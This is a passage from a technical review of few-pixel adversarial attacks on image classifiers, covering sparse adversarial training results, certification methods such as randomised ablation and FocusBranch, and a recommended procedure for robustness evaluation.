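Training with PGD₀ seemed promising in 2019, when Croce and Hein's network kept 46.0% robust accuracy against CornerSearch at 10 pixels, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary network. Zhong and Liu trained a network with the same settings, and its robust accuracy was close to zero against the ensemble at 20 pixels. The extra pixels explain some of the drop, but so does the stronger attack, since the same network kept 16.5% against CornerSearch at 20 pixels.

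Training with Sparse-PGD also improved robust accuracy on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy against attacks that could change up to 200 pixels rose from 0.0% to 61.2%. On German traffic signs enlarged to 224 × 224, it rose from 0.3% to 85.4% against attacks that could change up to 600 pixels, about 1.2% of the image. Both tests used 500 images.

Resistance to scattered-pixel attacks gives only partial protection against patches. The TRADES network kept 61.7% robust accuracy against 20 scattered pixels but 26.7% against a 5 × 5 patch (25 pixels). Training on such patches raised robust accuracy against them to 55.9%. A classifier that has to withstand stickers or dirt therefore needs a separate test with patches.

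### Proving that no few-pixel attack exists

To establish a minimum for robust accuracy, one has to prove that no change of up to k pixels alters the prediction.

Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, makes this proof easy by changing the classifier. It shows a network many copies of the image, each with only r randomly chosen pixels visible, and takes a vote. A change to k of the N pixels can affect a copy only if at least one of them is visible, which happens with probability

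Δ = 1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r),

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from N. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, k changed pixels cannot push that share below p − Δ. The prediction is safe as long as p − Δ is above ½.

On an MNIST digit with 40 visible pixels, Δ is 0.23 for five changed pixels, so the winning class needs more than 73% of the votes to prove that the prediction is robust. For ten pixels it needs more than 91%. At 14 pixels Δ passes ½, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Showing fewer pixels would allow proofs for larger changes, but it also makes the images harder to classify. These numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured.

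Because p is estimated from a sample of copies, the proof holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It covers only the voting classifier, not the same network used in the normal way. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such certificates as strong but computationally demanding, because every prediction requires many runs of the network.

FocusBranch verifies an unmodified network. It replaces the margin with a linear function that is no higher than the true margin for any allowed image. The worst k-pixel change to a linear function is easy to find, because it changes the k pixels that can each lower the function most. If the function stays above zero after that change, no k-pixel attack exists.

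This bound is usually too loose, so FocusBranch splits the problem into cases that require some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen group. Suppose the linear function starts at 5, and the four most harmful pixels can lower it by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8. Together they can lower it by 5.3, which takes it below zero, so the proof fails. Now take a case where at least two of the four changed pixels must come from a group whose two most harmful pixels can lower it by 0.5 and 0.4. The most the four pixels can lower it is 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 4.4, so the function stays positive and that case is safe. FocusBranch keeps splitting the cases that fail and passes any it can't split further to an exact solver.

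Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for most of them. They first removed the images that σ-zero or earlier work had already broken. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the remaining images at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% (641 of 740) at five and 57% (367 of 646) at six. The best earlier verifier verified 375 of the 740 images at five pixels.

These percentages exclude the broken images, so they are not robust accuracies. Together, the attack and the verifier bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. The table shows these bounds for three networks, each tested on 100 images.

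| Network | Pixels | Verified | Not broken by σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 5 | 67 | 67 |
| | 6 | 55 | 62 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 5 | 52 | 57 |
| | 6 | 29 | 46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 5 | 32 | 54 |
| | 6 | 4 | 47 |

For the convolutional MNIST network at five pixels, the two counts agree, so exactly 67 of the 100 images are robust and σ-zero found an adversarial example for each of the other 33. For the Fashion-MNIST network at six pixels, the number of robust images could be anywhere from 4 to 47.

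This verification method is still far from practical for photographs. Deng and colleagues tested it against three-pixel changes on one CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, and verified four of the five images that remained from a set of ten. They report no results for ImageNet, so people testing ImageNet classifiers have to rely on attacks.

### A procedure for a test

**A test needs a fixed unit and fixed budgets.** Whole pixels are the usual unit for colour images, and mixing pixels with channel values can reverse a comparison. In tests by Césaire and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Sparse-RS with a limit of 10 pixels changed about 30 channel values, while SparseFool changed a median of 9. Counted in channel values, SparseFool seems more than three times as sparse, but its 9 values could lie in as many as 9 pixels.

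The budgets should cover the range in which robust accuracy falls. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, 3, 5 and 10 pixels are enough, because the ensemble reduced robust accuracy on one such network to 20.6%, 5.7% and 0.1% at those budgets. Adversarially trained networks need budgets that extend to 30 pixels or more. On MNIST, changing about 35 pixels can make people read a different digit.

It helps to run attacks both with and without gradients on the same images. Sparse-AutoAttack includes both kinds, and GRS is a useful addition. High robust accuracy under SparseFool alone is weak evidence of robustness. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 35%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Counting the images that only one of two attacks breaks gives a more precise comparison between them.

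Testers should check every successful attack by saving the altered image in the format the classifier will receive, reloading it, and confirming that every value is valid, no more than k pixels differ from the original, and the network still gets it wrong. This catches attacks that leave the valid range, as L1 DeepFool did, and changes that disappear when the file format rounds them. It also catches miscounted pixels, which are a particular risk with SAIF.

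An evaluation should report ordinary accuracy and a curve of robust accuracy at each budget, along with the attacks, their step counts and the number of restarts. An average pixel count is a poor substitute for the curve because a few difficult images can dominate it, as they did on the ResNet-18 above, where SparseFool changed a mean of 36.5 channel values and a median of 9.

**A test should check for signs that the gradients are misleading.** The GRS preprint's results at several budgets show examples of these signs. The table gives the robust accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks. It uses projected Sparse-PGD for the L-infinity-trained network and the better version of Sparse-PGD for the other.

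| Training | Attack | 5 pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | Sparse-PGD | 52.8% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| | Sparse-RS | 45.5% | 24.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | Sparse-PGD | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| | Sparse-RS | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

On the L-infinity-trained network, the two attacks give similar curves. On the other network, Sparse-PGD gained only eight points from a sixfold increase in the budget, while Sparse-RS gained more than 50. So a nearly flat curve under a gradient attack is a warning on its own, and a large lead for the gradient-free attack confirms the problem.

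Two other checks take less computation and need no second attack. The first compares the gradient's predictions with the true effect of changing a few hundred single pixels. A correlation near zero is common even on ordinary networks, but a clearly negative one suggests that the gradient leads the attack to choose counterproductive changes. The second check removes the pixel limit. An attacker who can change every pixel could replace the image with one from another class, so if the attack still fails, its search is faulty.

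Finally, the tester should increase the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. On the TRADES network, robust accuracy under an earlier version of GRS was 58.0% after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. If it is still falling when the computing budget runs out, the report should say so and give the last figure as an upper bound.
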